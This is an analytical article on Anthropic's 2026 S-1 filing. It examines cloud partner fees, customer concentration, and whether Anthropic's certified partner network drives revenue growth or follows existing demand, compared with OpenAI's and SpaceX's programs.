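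The cloud providers probably brought in some customers that Anthropic would not have reached. Other customers may have already wanted Claude and used an existing Amazon contract to save their lawyers time. The 47 percent would include both kinds of sale.

The 2025 figures also help clarify which companies Anthropic means by "channel partners". Fees to these partners rose by $341 million that year, Haranas reported, while Reuters estimated the two clouds' fees at $351 million. Nearly all the money must therefore have gone to cloud providers, and little to consultancies.

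The same calculation doesn't work for 2026. At 16 cents on the dollar, fees of $2.7 billion would require almost $17 billion of cloud sales, more than Anthropic's total revenue of $16.3 billion for the half-year. Either the cloud providers were taking a larger cut or Anthropic was paying other firms too. If the cloud providers had kept their 2025 cut and their 47 percent share of sales, they would have received about $1.2 billion. The remaining $1.5 billion would be 15 times the partner network's budget for the whole year, so consultancies are unlikely to have received most of it. It is more plausible that the cloud providers took a larger cut on a larger share of sales. Anthropic says changes in its distribution terms could affect these costs.

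The reported figures don't separate out sales that integrators and consultancies brought in. Such an amount would be hard to define because sales are classified by how the customer pays. When an integrator persuades an insurer to use Claude, the sale counts as cloud revenue if the insurer pays through Amazon and as a direct sale if it pays Anthropic directly.

Anthropic also depended heavily on a few buyers. Two unnamed customers each provided 12 percent of its 2025 revenue, according to 龙. Together they spent about $1.1 billion, and a network of thousands of partners would have to win many insurers to match that. Most of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts their freedom to leave with the billions Anthropic has promised to pay for computing power. If a large customer left, Anthropic's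 revenue would fall at once, but its count of certified partners might not change.

Anthropic warns on the cover of its preliminary *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the information may change. OpenAI's document might eventually give more detail about partners. SpaceX has reported Cursor's revenue but not the revenue from its Grok partners.

### Do partners bring in customers, or do customers bring in partners?

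A large partner network may increase a company's sales, but consultancies also learn the products their clients are already buying, which would produce a large network even if partners added nothing to sales. Anthropic is the only one of the three with enough published figures to compare network growth with revenue growth.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth over the previous quarter | The network |
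|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | Not given | Opened 12 March |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144 percent | Over 10,000 certified people on 3 June |
| Third | About $17.0 billion | 47 percent | Over 150,000 certified people on 30 September |

Anthropic earned more in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025. Its partner network can't have caused much of that growth, because it opened less than three weeks before the quarter ended. Some of the network's members may have done so, because Anthropic had alliances with Accenture, Deloitte and Cognizant before it opened.

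Growth then slowed while the number of certified people rose about fifteenfold. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown mainly to the models. He says users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, some customers had trouble with the data retention rules for Fable, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer, and he expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. If he is right about the models, their quality affected sales over those three months much more than the number of certified consultants did.

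That doesn't prove partners are ineffective. The insurer's project took four months, so a consultant certified in September could hardly have affected revenue by the end of that month. Percentage growth also tends to slow as a company gets larger, and Anthropic still added more than $5 billion to its quarterly revenue. Figures for the first half of 2027 would be a fairer test of the consultants certified in the autumn.

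Partners often say that demand came first. Tony Olzak told Millward that Trace3 chose Anthropic partly because Claude was popular with employees and partly because Anthropic's bet on coding tools was succeeding. Shub Bhowmick of Tredence told Haranas that "customers are asking for the OpenAI models". In CRN's *Anthropic Takes Step Toward IPO Amid Channel Development*, another chief executive said the firm was seeing demand for Claude "firsthand". Partners have a reason to say this, since a consultancy looks more attractive when its chosen product is in demand, but they credited the products when they could have claimed the credit themselves.

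Caylent's experience fits too, since the customers Anthropic introduced to it were already talking to Anthropic.

Demand for coding tools can also start without a consultancy, because programmers can start using them by themselves. According to Futurum Group, Claude Code's annualized revenue was over $2.5 billion by February 2026, before the partner network existed. That was about 18 percent of Anthropic's total at the time. AI Tool Briefing put the share at 50 to 60 percent by the spring, but that would have required extraordinary growth within a few months and needs better evidence.

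Forrester thought Cursor's popularity with programmers would get SpaceX into companies but wouldn't be enough to sell them a platform for every department. Partners may therefore matter more after the first purchase than in winning it. The insurer had already bought its licences but might have let them lapse without the integrator.

Some partners are also large customers, which makes the connection between network size and adoption look stronger than it is. According to Anthropic figures in Channel Dive, more than a million people use Claude at four big consultancies, and they count as business users whether or not their firms install it for anyone else. Their subscriptions probably account for little of Anthropic's revenue. At a hypothetical $20 a month each, a million users would bring in $60 million a quarter, less than half a percent of its third-quarter revenue.

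The connection between partner counts and model use is even weaker when firms join several programs. Suppose the same hundred consultancies belonged to all three networks, and their clients chose Claude for 70 projects, GPT for 25 and Grok for five. The three partner counts would be identical, even though clients chose Claude fourteen times as often as Grok. Bain belongs to all three programs, so its membership doesn't help predict which model its next client will buy.

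Anthropic could publish better evidence without much extra work. Its Partner Hub lets partners check on the deals they registered, so the company could report how much those customers spend. That total would still give partners too much credit, because some of the customers would have bought Claude anyway.

An experiment could separate the two effects. Suppose OpenAI has 200 customers with stalled trials and subsidises a partner's work at 100 of them, chosen at random. Six months later, 60 of those customers have a system in daily use, compared with 40 of the 100 without a subsidy. The subsidised help would then account for about 20 of the 60 successes. OpenAI already helps pay for such projects, so the main change would be choosing customers at random. If account executives chose instead, they might pick the customers most likely to succeed, which would make the partners look more effective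 than they were.
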